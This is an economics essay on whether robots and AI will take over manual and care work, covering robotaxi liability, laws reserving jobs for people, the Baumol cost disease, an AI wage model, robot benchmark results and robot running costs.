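When a human taxi driver causes a crash, the injured person usually claims against the driver or the taxi company, and their insurer pays. Waymo's cars have no driver, and Waymo both designs the driving system and operates the cars, so the claim goes to the company or its insurer. American states mostly apply their existing law on negligence and defective products to these claims. Britain passed a specific law in 2018, under which the car's insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to prove that the software was defective.

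A rough calculation suggests that ordinary claims will not stop driverless taxis. Suppose a property claim costs $5,000 and an injury claim $50,000 (invented figures). On the claim counts above, human drivers would cost their insurers 6.7 cents a mile and Waymo 0.6 cents. A driver who earns $20 an hour and covers 15 miles an hour costs $1.33 a mile in wages. Even if courts awarded twenty times as much for each claim against Waymo, liability would add less than 12 cents a mile, far less than the driver's wage.

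One bad crash can hurt a robotaxi company more through regulators than through the courts. In October 2023, a car belonging to Waymo's competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, accusing the company of withholding information about the crash. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

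Liability could be a bigger obstacle for robots that wire houses or lift frail patients. A wiring fault may start a fire years later, when it is hard to tell who caused the fault, and insurers have no record for such machines comparable to 25 million miles of driving.

### New laws that reserve work for people

Some legislatures have begun to regulate AI before it takes over the work. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI. Licensed therapists may use it for administrative work such as scheduling and records, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada passed similar restrictions the same year.

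Oregon adopted a narrower rule, also in 2025, which stops AI systems from using the title of nurse. It doesn't restrict the work, so a hospital could use software to answer patients' questions or monitor their vital signs as long as nobody called it a nurse. The Illinois law is closer to a true barrier because it reserves therapy itself for licensed professionals. It will be hard to enforce in borderline cases, since a general-purpose chatbot can comfort someone without anyone advertising the conversation as therapy.

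By contrast, CMS repealed the main provisions of its nursing-home staffing rule in December 2025. Two federal courts had already struck them down by that July, when Congress barred CMS from enforcing the minimum until the end of September 2034. Homes must now have a registered nurse on duty for at least eight consecutive hours a day, instead of around the clock, though many states set their own minimums.

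The repeal of the Biden-era staffing rule for nursing homes had nothing to do with machines. Bloomberg Government's *HHS Moves to Kill Biden-Era Nursing Home Staffing Standards* (2025) reports that Republican-led states and nursing-home associations had sued over the cost. Rural homes also said they could not find enough nurses. The rule never took effect, and the number of aides had grown for decades without it. Its repeal still shows how weak a staffing minimum can be when employers oppose it and can point to a shortage of workers.

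### Years or decades?

One view is that law only delays a machine for some years, because the savings eventually become too large to ignore or customers can get the service more cheaply elsewhere. The railways fit this view, since they were losing freight to trucks, could see trains running without firemen in Canada, and expected to save enough to pay for generous settlements. Dockers accepted money for similar reasons. Waymo's expansion from one city to 14 in six years also fits, since each state that allowed the cars produced safety figures and satisfied passengers that the next state could consider.

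The other view is that a rule can last for decades when voters and the people who do the work both want it. New Jersey has banned motorists from pumping their own gasoline since 1949, though the task takes no skill and drivers in almost every other state do it themselves. Oregon adopted a similar ban in 1951 and did not fully lift it until 2023. Attendants keep their jobs, many drivers like staying in the car, and the cost to each driver is small. The politics of driverless taxis are partly similar. In a Pew poll in February 2026, 71 percent of Americans said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car, so a governor who sides with the drivers' union risks little opposition from other voters.

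Competition between places affects taxis less than it affected freight. A factory owner could switch from rail to truck, but someone crossing Manhattan can't use a taxi in Phoenix instead. Plumbing, house repairs and personal care are just as local, so a state that reserved them for people would not lose the work to its neighbours. That removes one of the two pressures that ended the firemen's jobs in most of the country.

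But a machine could save a family much more in home care than at a gas pump. A driver who buys 500 gallons a year and pays 5 cents extra for each loses $25. A family that employs an aide for 40 hours a week at $17 an hour spends about $35,000 a year. If a machine could do the same work for half that, the family would have a strong reason to want it legalised, and so would governments, which pay for much of the country's long-term care. If families trusted the machine, New Jersey's ban would probably be a poor guide to how long a similar law would last in home care.

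New York's refusal is more relevant because the wage saving there is also large. But it dates from 2026, which is too recent to show whether it will last, since the firemen's protection also looked solid for its first twenty years.

No law would have to be repealed for machines to do most manual work. Only 7 percent of building cleaners and 16 percent of construction workers hold a licence, and many of those licences would let the holder supervise a machine. Liability law would apply if a robot dropped a patient or flooded a kitchen, but it would not ban robots from the work. Legislators who wanted to keep such work for people would have to pass new laws, as Illinois did for therapy. Taxi drivers in New York and Massachusetts had unions and an existing ban to defend when Waymo arrived, but most cleaners and home aides have neither.

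## Did rising demand keep people in jobs that machines could not speed up?

Few cleaners or home aides had a licence or a strong union, yet their share of American employment rose. Households, insurers and governments kept paying for their work while machine-made goods became cheaper. The usual explanation is the Baumol effect, in which productivity grows slowly but demand holds up when prices rise.

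The idea came from William Baumol and William Bowen's *Performing Arts* (1966), a study of why theatres and orchestras were always short of money. They observed that output per hour in the American economy had grown by about 2 percent a year for half a century. But in a live performance there is little labour to save, because the performer's labour is itself the product. When wages rise, a car factory can cover the increase with higher productivity, but an orchestra has to charge more for tickets or find a donor.

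Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, extended the argument to teaching, city services and restaurants. People who buy an air conditioner don't care how many hours of work went into it, but parents care how many children share a teacher. They would not accept that a school had doubled its productivity by doubling its class sizes.

### One wage, two rates of progress

Suppose an economy has a slow sector, $s$, and a fast sector, $f$. Workers can move between them, so both must pay the same wage, $W$. If labour is the only cost, the price of a unit is the wage divided by output per hour, $A$:

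$$\frac{p_s}{p_f}=\frac{W/A_s}{W/A_f}=\frac{A_f}{A_s}$$

Because the wage cancels out, the slow sector's relative price rises exactly as fast as its productivity falls behind. This rate is the gap, $g$.

Employment depends on how buyers respond. When the slow sector's relative price rises by 1 percent, buyers reduce the quantity they want from it, relative to the fast sector, by $\sigma$ percent, where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. But each unit also needs 1 percent more labour relative to a unit from the fast sector. The ratio of slow-sector to fast-sector jobs therefore grows at the rate

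$$(1-\sigma)\,g$$

If the gap is 2.5 percentage points a year for 50 years and $\sigma$ is 0.3, the relative price rises by a factor of $e^{0.025\times50}$, or about 3.5. The ratio of slow-sector jobs to other jobs rises by a factor of $e^{0.7\times0.025\times50}$, or about 2.4. If the slow sector started with 20 percent of jobs, that ratio goes from 0.25 to 0.60, and the sector's share of jobs reaches about 37 percent.

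People in this economy end up with more of both goods and services. If productivity in the slow sector never improves and the workforce stays the same size, slow-sector output rises by about 87 percent because more people work there, even as services become 3.5 times as expensive relative to goods. Fast-sector output rises by about 170 percent with fewer workers.

If $\sigma$ were 1, the slow sector would keep its 20 percent of jobs. If it were 1.5, the sector's share would fall to about 12 percent, because buyers would switch to other things faster than the work became more labour-intensive. Baumol expected some activities to decline in this way. He predicted that hand-made pottery would become a luxury and that amateurs would take over some of the performing arts, and he noted that large houses that needed a staff were already hard to sell. Domestic service fits this prediction well, because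 householders largely took over the work themselves.

The model doesn't explain why the productivity gap exists. Baumol argued that an activity's technology largely determines whether its productivity grows slowly, but his own examples show how uncertain that judgement is. He counted retailing among the slow activities, yet barcodes, larger stores and better logistics later made it one of the faster-improving services. The Baumol effect also can't explain why productivity in construction rose until the late 1960s and then stopped rising. It explains what happens to prices and jobs once a gap exists, whether the gap comes from working in crawl spaces, following building codes or giving patients the attention they want from a nurse.

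### Who kept paying

Several changes raised demand for services at the same time, and the two-sector model leaves them all out.

Families may spend a larger share of their income on health and education as they get richer. The economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones argued that this is rational for health care, because a third television adds little to a comfortable life, but an extra year of life is worth more when that life is comfortable. They predicted that Americans would want to spend 30 percent or more of their income on health by 2050. Other economists tested the idea in parts of the United States where oil booms had raised incomes. Health spending there rose by a smaller percentage than income did, so rising income alone would not have increased health's share. The test may miss part of the effect, because decades of rising national income might lead to new treatments, while a boom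 in one region doesn't.

The share of Americans aged 65 or older rose from about 4 percent in 1910 to 12 percent in 2000. Older people need more nursing whatever it costs.

**Public payment and insurance.** American patients paid nearly half of the country's health spending out of pocket in 1960 and now pay about a tenth. Someone who pays a tenth of the bill pays only $10 of a $100 price increase, so the increase does little to discourage them. Taxpayers also fund most schooling. These arrangements lower $\sigma$ in the model.

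As more women took paid jobs, families hired people for care work that wives and daughters had done without pay. This raises employment in care without any change in productivity or in how much care people want.

These causes matter for forecasting because they could end at different times. Ageing will continue for decades whatever happens to wages. Public funding depends on government budgets, and the shift from unpaid to paid care slows once most potential carers already have jobs.

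### What happened to prices

Helland and Tabarrok (2019), in *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?*, compared American prices since 1950, adjusted for inflation. A new car cost half as much in 2016 as in 1950, while maintaining one cost 75 percent more. The comparison is useful because both prices involve the same product, which factories mass-produce but mechanics repair one at a time.

| Good or service | Real price in 2016 (1950 = 100) |
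|---|---|
| Higher education | 586 |
| Elementary and secondary education | 534 |
| Health care and professional services | more than 300 |
| Car maintenance | 175 |
| New cars | about 50 |
| Home appliances | about 14 |

The rising cost of teachers is the main reason education has become more expensive. Instructional spending per teacher, nearly all of it pay and benefits, rose 2.6-fold in real terms between 1950 and 2013, and schools also hired more teachers per pupil. Helland and Tabarrok reject the popular theory that administrators and lavish campuses caused the increase. Administration stayed at about 16 percent of spending at public colleges from 1980 to 2014, so it grew no faster than the rest of the budget.

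The real incomes of doctors and nurses roughly tripled between 1960 and 2016, while the number of each per person more than doubled. Americans bought more health care even as it became more expensive, although rising costs alone would have made them buy less. Productivity growth in other industries can cause both changes because it raises wages, which makes care more expensive, and incomes, which lets people buy more of it.

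Schools and hospitals have unusual customers and rules, so case studies of them could be misleading. Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, used data on American industries from 1948 to 2001. Industries with slow technological progress clearly had rising relative prices, but their output fell relative to that of other industries. This is compatible with Americans buying more health care, because output can grow in absolute terms while falling in relative terms. In the worked example, slow-sector output rose but fell by about 31 percent relative to fast-sector output.

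Helland and Tabarrok examined 139 industries between 1987 and 2016. Prices rose most where productivity grew least, especially in industries that employed many college graduates. The amount of federal regulation explained little of the differences in price growth among industries, and the market share of the four largest firms explained almost none once they excluded oil products and tobacco.

This test has the same weakness as the official figures for construction. If a price index misses improvements in quality, it overstates price growth and understates productivity growth, so the predicted pattern appears even where there is no Baumol effect. Helland and Tabarrok reply that the differences are too large for this error to explain. By their figures, manufacturing productivity rose sixfold relative to productivity in health, education and government services between 1950 and 2010. Economists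 still disagree about particular industries. In Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease*, a panel mostly accepts the effect, but some members think health care and education have more room for efficiency than people usually recognise.

The assumption of equal wages also fits some occupations badly. Doctors' and nurses' real incomes tripled, while those of barbers and bus drivers hardly changed. Hospitals have to compete with other employers of skilled graduates, but barbers may have few better-paid alternatives. The Baumol effect therefore explains the cost of nurses and teachers better than that of cleaners or hairdressers. Low-paid services may also face more elastic demand. Deming and colleagues found that these jobs stopped growing when wages at the bottom of the labour market rose in the 2010s. In the model with $\sigma$ below 1, they would have gained share as they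 became more expensive.

### Construction is the awkward case

Builders' share of American employment fell by almost a third between 1910 and 2000. If low productivity growth were enough to preserve jobs, that share should have risen. Part of the fall is easy to explain, because construction productivity was still rising quickly in the 1950s and much of the 1960s. The years since 1970 are harder to explain. Between 1970 and 2020, the official price of construction rose 2.7-fold relative to other prices. With $\sigma$ at 0.3, the ratio of construction jobs to other jobs should have doubled, but the industry employed about 5 percent of Americans on payrolls in both years.

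A constant share of jobs alongside a rising relative price implies an elasticity of about 1. On that reading, customers spend a roughly constant share of their money on construction and buy less of it as its price rises, for example by putting off a new roof or patching a bridge instead of replacing it.

That estimate is unreliable for three reasons. The first is that the price rise may be smaller than the official index suggests. Helland and Tabarrok estimate that the real cost of residential construction has risen only about 40 percent since 1950. With that figure, the model would predict that the ratio of jobs rose by about a quarter rather than doubling.

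Demand for new buildings also depends on population growth, because buildings last. A town of 1,000 houses that replaces 1 percent of them each year needs 27 new houses a year if its population grows by 1.7 percent annually, as the American population did in the 1950s. If growth falls to 0.7 percent, the rate of the 2010s, the town needs only 17, and its builders lose more than a third of their work even though nobody has become less willing to pay for a house.

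Towns often refuse permits for houses that buyers would pay for. Construction employment in those towns is low because of these refusals, so it is a poor measure of demand for housing.

The Baumol effect doesn't explain some construction costs. A new subway line in New York or Los Angeles costs 2 to 10 times as much as one in other rich countries, even though wages are high there too. Helland and Tabarrok blame labour contracts that require inefficient methods and a legal system that lets many parties block a project. Taxpayers have responded to the high costs by keeping century-old tunnels in service.

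Construction shows that an occupation can be hard to mechanize and still make up a shrinking share of jobs. Nursing's share grew through the Baumol effect because patients and governments kept buying care at higher prices, but builders could not count on their customers to do the same. If AI made everything else cheaper, demand for repairs might hold up better than demand for new construction, because an owner can put off building an extension more easily than fixing a burst pipe.

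### If software takes the office work

In Baumol's account, people move from factories into services. AI could move them from offices into manual and personal work. Kording and Marinescu (2025) model this second shift in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*. They divide the economy into intelligence tasks, which can be done remotely, and physical tasks, which must be done in person. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical even though they require a lot of thought. By their measure, about 30 percent of American workers have physical jobs.

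Total output, $Y$, requires both kinds of work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.6 between them. Nobody has measured that elasticity, so Kording and Marinescu borrow an estimate for capital and labour in American factories. AI gradually takes over the intelligence tasks, and the people who did them move into physical jobs, where the stock of tools, vehicles and buildings stays fixed. In the baseline version, the wage, $w$, follows a simple rule:

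$$w = c\left(\frac{Y}{L_P}\right)^{1/0.6}$$

$L_P$ is the number of people in physical jobs and $c$ is a constant. Automation raises $Y$, which pushes wages up because physical work is worth more in a richer economy. Automation also raises $L_P$, which pushes wages down because more people share the same vans and tools.

Suppose early automation raises output by 20 percent and moves only a few people into physical work, from 30 to 33 in every hundred workers. Wages rise by about 16 percent. If a later wave raises output by only 10 percent but increases physical workers from 40 to 50 in every hundred, wages fall by about 19 percent. These examples are invented, but they follow the rule. Electricians and care workers would lose pay in the second wave even though machines had taken over none of their work.

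Wages in the baseline simulation rise and then fall in this way. According to Business Insider's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says*, Marinescu warns that wage growth may slow once AI has automated about a third of cognitive tasks. The paper roughly estimates that computers had automated 14 percent of intelligence tasks by 2018.

Kording and Marinescu chose two of the model's weights to produce the hump in wages, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. When they raise one of them, the weight of physical work in total output, from 0.20 to 0.35, wages rise throughout. The baseline also holds the amount of AI fixed while automation spreads. If AI capacity doubles every six months, or even every two years, wages rise and then level off instead of falling. Doubling the stock of physical capital raises the peak. In their magazine article *The key detail everyone's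 getting wrong about AI and the economy*, they describe the hump as a possibility, not a prediction.

Wages depend heavily on how easily online services replace in-person ones. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.9 instead of 0.6, wages end far below where they started, because customers switch to the cheap digital version. If it is 0.5, wages end higher than they started. Wages are more likely to fall when customers accept the digital version, as when a lonely patient accepts a chatbot instead of a visitor, and more likely to rise when the job needs someone in person, such as fixing a burst pipe.

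The largest omission is robots. Kording and Marinescu assume that machines replace physical labour slowly, because robot prices have fallen much more gradually than the cost of computing. If AI helped engineers design and build better robots, the stock of equipment might no longer be fixed, and displaced office workers might no longer be able to move into physical jobs.

### Hiring and pay so far

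The model offers one test that doesn't depend on the chosen weights. In the baseline, automation can reduce wages only if the share of people in physical jobs rises. (The magazine article states this condition backwards.)

Health care appears to meet the condition. Between the end of 2023 and September 2025, employment in health and social care grew three to four times as fast as total employment in the United States, Britain and Japan, according to Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025). The sector's share of jobs was approaching 14 to 15 percent. Growth was weaker in the euro area. But Haver Analytics attributes the hiring mainly to ageing populations and COVID backlogs, which would have increased it even without AI. Kording and Marinescu cite contrary evidence that firms using AI grew faster than those that didn't, so occupations common in firms without AI, such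 as food preparation, lost share.

Employers in the trades describe a shortage of workers. *Skilled trades leaders admit 'nothing is future-proof'* (Fore, 2026) reports that they expect to fill about 1.7 million openings a year in the United States until 2034, and that roughly a quarter of the 18 million existing workers are over 55. Linda Hubbard, chief executive of the workwear company Carhartt, expects data centres and other infrastructure to create work faster than AI can save labour.

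Most of those openings must replace people who retire or change occupation. If they were all new jobs, the trades would double in size in less than eleven years. Retirement alone would account for about 450,000 openings a year if everyone over 55 left within a decade. A large number of openings is therefore weak evidence that demand is growing.

Pay would be better evidence, since employers who can't find enough workers should have to offer more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' median annual wages give little sign of this for electricians up to 2024:

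| Occupation | May 2019 | May 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | $56,180 | $62,350 | Up 11% |
| Home health and personal care aides | $25,280 | $34,900 | Up 38% |
| All workers | $39,810 | $49,500 | Up 24% |

Consumer prices rose by about 23 percent over the same period, so the typical electrician's pay bought less in 2024 than in 2019. An influx of apprentices could have lowered the median without any individual taking a pay cut, and the figures predate much of the data-centre boom. Aides' pay rose by a much larger percentage, but it started very low, and low wages were rising in many industries at the time. Neither change looks like the result of office workers crowding into manual jobs. That would have held down aides' wages too, and it would have taken longer, because a laid-off accountant needs years of training to become an electrician.

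### When the machine arrives

The Baumol effect makes a service expensive because its cost depends on wages. Once a machine does the work, the cost depends on the machine. People once washed dishes and cut lawns for a living, but as wages rose, households bought appliances instead. Helland and Tabarrok expect the effect to fade wherever capital becomes a better substitute for labour.

Rising wages also bring that moment closer. In the worked example, the slow sector's wages rise by 2.5 percent a year relative to the price of goods. Suppose a care robot costs three times as much as an aide for the same work, and its price keeps pace with that of other manufactured goods. It would become cheaper than the aide after about 44 years, even if engineers never improved it. The rising cost that increases an occupation's share of spending also makes the occupation more attractive to automate.

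People who lose their work to machines would then look for jobs in the occupations that remain. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) includes a case in which society reserves some jobs for people, such as priests and judges, even though machines could do them. If there are enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages can keep growing after full automation becomes technically possible. Otherwise, they could become crowded, much as physical jobs do in Kording and Marinescu's model.

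Until machines take over the slow activities, those activities make up a growing share of spending, and measured economic growth slows. In *Beware arguments from cost disease* (2025), Coey warns against concluding from this that life would barely improve. In Coey's example, an economy produces houses and computer code, and only code gets cheaper. Statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. As code becomes almost free, its weight and measured growth both shrink towards zero, even though people have far more code than before.

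The two-sector model shows how large the gain could be. If the slow sector starts with a share $s$ of spending and never improves, unlimited productivity growth in the fast sector can multiply living standards by at most

$$s^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

With $s$ at 20 percent and $\sigma$ at 0.3, as in the worked example, the limit on the gain is about tenfold. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, it would be 25-fold, which supports Coey's point that inventing better substitutes for slow services matters as much as making the fast sector faster. The gain would also vary between households. A disabled person who spends 60 percent of their income on care and housing repairs, and whose income kept up with wages, could become at most about twice as well off with $\sigma$ at 0.3, however cheap software and manufactured goods became.

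## How well do robots do building, repair and household work now?

The limit on how much better off that disabled person could become holds only while people do the care and repairs. Most measures of AI exposure suggest people will keep doing this work. Economists, and since August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics, rank occupations by how much of their work AI could do or speed up, and manual trades are usually near the bottom. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, used language models to score about 19,000 O\*NET tasks. Management, science and engineering occupations were the most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction the least.

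These rankings are weak evidence about robots. The index by Eloundou and colleagues (2024), which Schaal used as a model, counts a task as exposed if GPT-4 could halve the time it takes. A chatbot can't halve the time it takes to replace a boiler, so heating engineers get a low score. They would get the same score even if a robot that could do the job were about to go on sale.

Schaal tries to avoid this problem by scoring features that should matter whatever today's software can do: how much people differ in their ability, how much digital training data exists, how much tacit knowledge the task needs, and how far brains outperform neural networks at that kind of learning. But the amount of training data can change, because companies can collect more. Schaal's scores also correlate at 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, so the two share about half their variation. An index of lasting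 difficulty would ideally overlap less with a measure of what one 2023 chatbot could do. Tests of actual robots are better evidence, and there are now a good number of them.

### From programmed to trained robots

Engineers program a robot by specifying each movement in advance. To train a robot instead, people steer it through a task many times while a computer records its camera images and joint movements. A neural network then learns to produce the movements from the images.

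Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces how language models came to control robots. In April 2022, Google researchers released SayCan, which used a language model to break a request into steps. If asked to clean up a spill, the robot would get a rag and then go to the spill. The language model could not move the arm, so other software did that. A year later, Google trained an image-reading language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations so that it could output the gripper's position and rotation directly. Roboticists call this a vision-language-action model. The largest version could issue only one to three commands a second, which is too slow to catch something that slips.

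Many newer systems therefore pair a slow model with a fast one. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's version. A planning model monitors the room, works out the steps and tracks progress, while an action model turns each step into movements of the arms, hands and legs. If a step fails, the planning model can trigger another attempt.

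Robots can also practise in simulation, where they can repeat a task thousands of times without breaking anything. This works well for walking but less well for handling cloth, stiff cable or a tight thread, because simulators poorly reproduce how these bend and rub. Google now uses one of its general models, Gemini 4 Argon, to generate simulated training data from real scenes and to analyse failures, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

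Training changes the arithmetic that protected the plumber. A programmed robot needed a new setup for every crawl space, so nobody could spread the cost. With a trained robot, it helps to split the setup cost in two:

$$\text{cost per job}=\frac{T}{N}+J+c$$

$T$ is the cost of training the robot for a type of job, $N$ is the number of those jobs the whole fleet does, $J$ is the setup cost at each site, and $c$ is the running cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that training a pipe-repair robot costs $50 million and the fleet mends 5 million pipes. Training then adds $10 per pipe to the $70 of setup and running costs in the earlier crawl-space example. The total of $80 is still well below the plumber's $120. The developer still pays for variety, but mostly once, during training, instead of at every house.

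$T$ may also be falling. Parada reports that Google can adapt a small version of its model to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. In October, the robotics company Physical Intelligence opened a service that lets customers train its models on recordings from their own robots (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), one of those models, π0.7, folded clothes with two industrial arms that it had previously used only for other tasks. It had learned to fold only on much smaller, hobby-grade arms.

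All of this depends on $J$ staying low, which requires a robot to cope with places it has never been.

### Homes, factories and simulations

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, ran the most direct test of household work in unfamiliar homes. It sent robots into 30 homes they had never seen to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots succeeded in 56 percent of trials. A model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour succeeded in 9 percent. Figure ran the test itself and chose the chores. Even so, robots that can finish these chores more than half the time have partly overcome the barrier that kept twentieth-century machines out of homes, though they are still far from providing a service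 anyone would pay for by the hour.

Success rates are higher where the surroundings vary less. DeepMind released its next model in November, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable of its kind. The headline result came from two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany, where humanoid robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the right containers with a 96 percent success rate. Gasgoo describes the project as a proof of concept. The Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) notes that DeepMind did not disclose how long the task took, how many attempts the trial included or how fast the line was moving. Without those figures, nobody outside the project can work out whether the robots would save Mercedes money.

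The same model's success rate varied more on other tasks. It closed the lid of a toolbox in 93 percent of attempts, took a hanging mug down and put it on a table in 75 percent, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 percent, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The earlier model that DeepMind used for comparison succeeded in 0, 29 and 0 percent of attempts, respectively.

General language models have recently become good at controlling robots, though they weren't built mainly for that. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave several of them a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks and could keep its notes and code. It then faced ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes,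 and the runner-up in 43. Astra never failed at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Real robots may also do worse than simulated ones, because their grippers slip and their cameras get dirty.

Results on real robots are lower but rising fast. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, tests models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2 percent in November, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It was the first model to tie a knot in a rope or spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

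Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such tests. On five benchmarks that it has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least four times in five rose from 17 to 25 percent over a year, then to 43 percent in the next three months. In one real-robot test, the best language model finishes about one in ten of the hardest tasks. After another year, the best model would finish nine in ten at the pace since September, but only about a quarter at the average pace of the past two years. These forecasts are so far apart that performance in late 2027 is very uncertain. Most of the recent jump came from two models released eight days apart, so it is weak evidence that the faster pace will continue.

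### Machines that builders already pay for

Construction companies have used robots for years, though most of these machines rely little on the recent advances. Built Robotics makes excavators that dig trenches without an operator and a machine that drives steel piles for solar farms. Dusty Robotics' wheeled printer draws the floor plan on a concrete slab, so workers don't have to mark out each wall with tape and chalk. Canvas sells a machine that sprays and sands the joints between sheets of drywall after people have hung them, and the toolmaker Hilti sells one that drills holes in ceilings.

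Contractors pay for these machines on ordinary projects, so the machines are further along commercially than the humanoids at Mercedes. Each does one step, and people do the rest. Like earlier automation, they mostly succeed at tasks that are repeated many times in a tidy place. A large solar farm, for example, needs tens of thousands of identical piles on cleared ground.

Bricklaying machines have been harder to sell, though the work seems just as suitable for robots. The American company Construction Robotics built a machine in the 2010s that laid bricks much faster than a mason, although masons still had to tidy the joints and do the corners. The Australian company FBR's truck-mounted Hadrian X sets large blocks with adhesive from a long boom and has built the walls of houses in Australia and Florida. Neither machine has become common. A bricklaying machine has to travel to each site,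 needs room to work, and does only one part of a house, so a builder who puts up four houses a year can't keep it busy.

In homes, the only robots in wide use are vacuum cleaners, lawnmowers and similar machines that move around a flat surface. Humanoids for the home are at an earlier stage. The robotics company 1X offers one called NEO for $20,000. In a 2025 Wall Street Journal test, NEO loaded a dishwasher and folded laundry, but a person wearing a virtual-reality headset was controlling it from elsewhere. The test showed that the robot's body could do the work, though slowly. It also suggested that companies could run home robots before the software is ready by employing people to control them remotely, possibly from another country.

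### A hundred steps

A success rate that sounds high can still be too low for a long job. If a job has $n$ steps and the robot succeeds at each with probability $p$, it finishes unaided with probability

$$p^n$$

A robot that succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step job without help only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it finishes 90 percent of the time. DeepMind has not made clear whether the 96 percent in the Mercedes result refers to single brackets. If it does, the robot would get all the brackets right in a ten-bracket container about two times in three.

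A robot can often recover from a failed step, for example by picking up the towel and trying again, but the formula assumes that one failure ruins the job. If the planning model detects and corrects nine failures in ten, a robot that succeeds at 99 percent of steps performs like one that succeeds at 99.9 percent. Detecting errors may therefore be as valuable as making fewer of them. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that its planning model can recognise when to stop an action, such as pouring coffee, with 91.3 percent accuracy and an average error of just under a second. That is probably good enough for tidying a shelf, but a second is a long time when water is coming out of a pipe.

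Some mistakes can't be undone. A robot can refold a shirt, but it can't lengthen a pipe it has cut too short, and if it drills through a gas line, the job has to stop. An error rate that is a nuisance in housework is therefore a serious risk in repair. People make these mistakes too, so robots should be compared with tradespeople, whose error rates hardly anyone has measured.

When a robot gets stuck, a person has to step in. A robot that completes each step correctly 99 percent of the time will need help once, on average, in a 100-step job. If the job takes two hours and a remote operator can fix the problem in ten minutes, one operator could in principle look after about a dozen robots. But if a plumber has to travel across town to fix it, using the robot may be no better than sending the plumber to do the whole job.

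### What a robot costs per hour

Supervision turns out to matter more than the price of the robot. The hourly cost, $R$ in the earlier rule for when a firm uses a machine, is roughly

$$R=\frac{P/L+M}{H\,u}+\frac{w}{k}+e$$

where $P$ is the price, $L$ the life in years, $M$ the yearly upkeep, $H$ the hours per year that the owner wants to use the robot, and $u$ the fraction of those hours in which it works. A supervisor who earns $w$ an hour looks after $k$ robots, and $e$ is the hourly cost of computing and electricity.

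Take a robot with its tools for $100,000 that lasts five years and needs $15,000 of upkeep a year. If it works for 80 percent of a 2,000-hour year, the machine itself costs about $22 an hour. Add $5 for computing and a supervisor at $50 an hour. (All of these are invented.) The median American electrician earned about $30 an hour in 2024, and benefits and payroll taxes bring the employer's cost to roughly $42. The table gives the cost of getting as much done as the electrician does in an hour:

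| Robots per supervisor | Robot as fast as the electrician | Robot half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $77 | $154 |
| 4 | $39 | $79 |
| 20 | $29 | $59 |

The robot costs less than the electrician only if it works as fast and shares its supervisor with several other robots. Unitree lists a small humanoid at $13,500, but even a free robot would cost more than the electrician if it needed its own full-time supervisor.

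Computing costs more than this example allows if a general language model controls the robot. Playground found that on the hardest real-robot tasks, the best such model takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing for each task it completes, including failed attempts. That is $230 an hour, excluding the cost of the robot. Most of the $115 comes from failed attempts, so the cost would drop to about $12 a task if the model succeeded nine times in ten. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90 percent of trials on an object-selection test, compared with 30 percent for conventional control software, but each attempt cost about $5. Specialised action models are smaller and much cheaper to run.

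The formula also favours factories because robots can work more hours there. A robot at Mercedes can work three shifts, while one that repairs kitchens would spend part of the day in a van and couldn't drill at night.

### Does a robot need to feel?

Some roboticists think better software won't be enough. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba robot vacuum, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that human skill with objects depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and today's robot hands have nothing comparable. Brooks adds that companies mostly train robots on video, which doesn't record how hard a person squeezed or when a screw began to bind.

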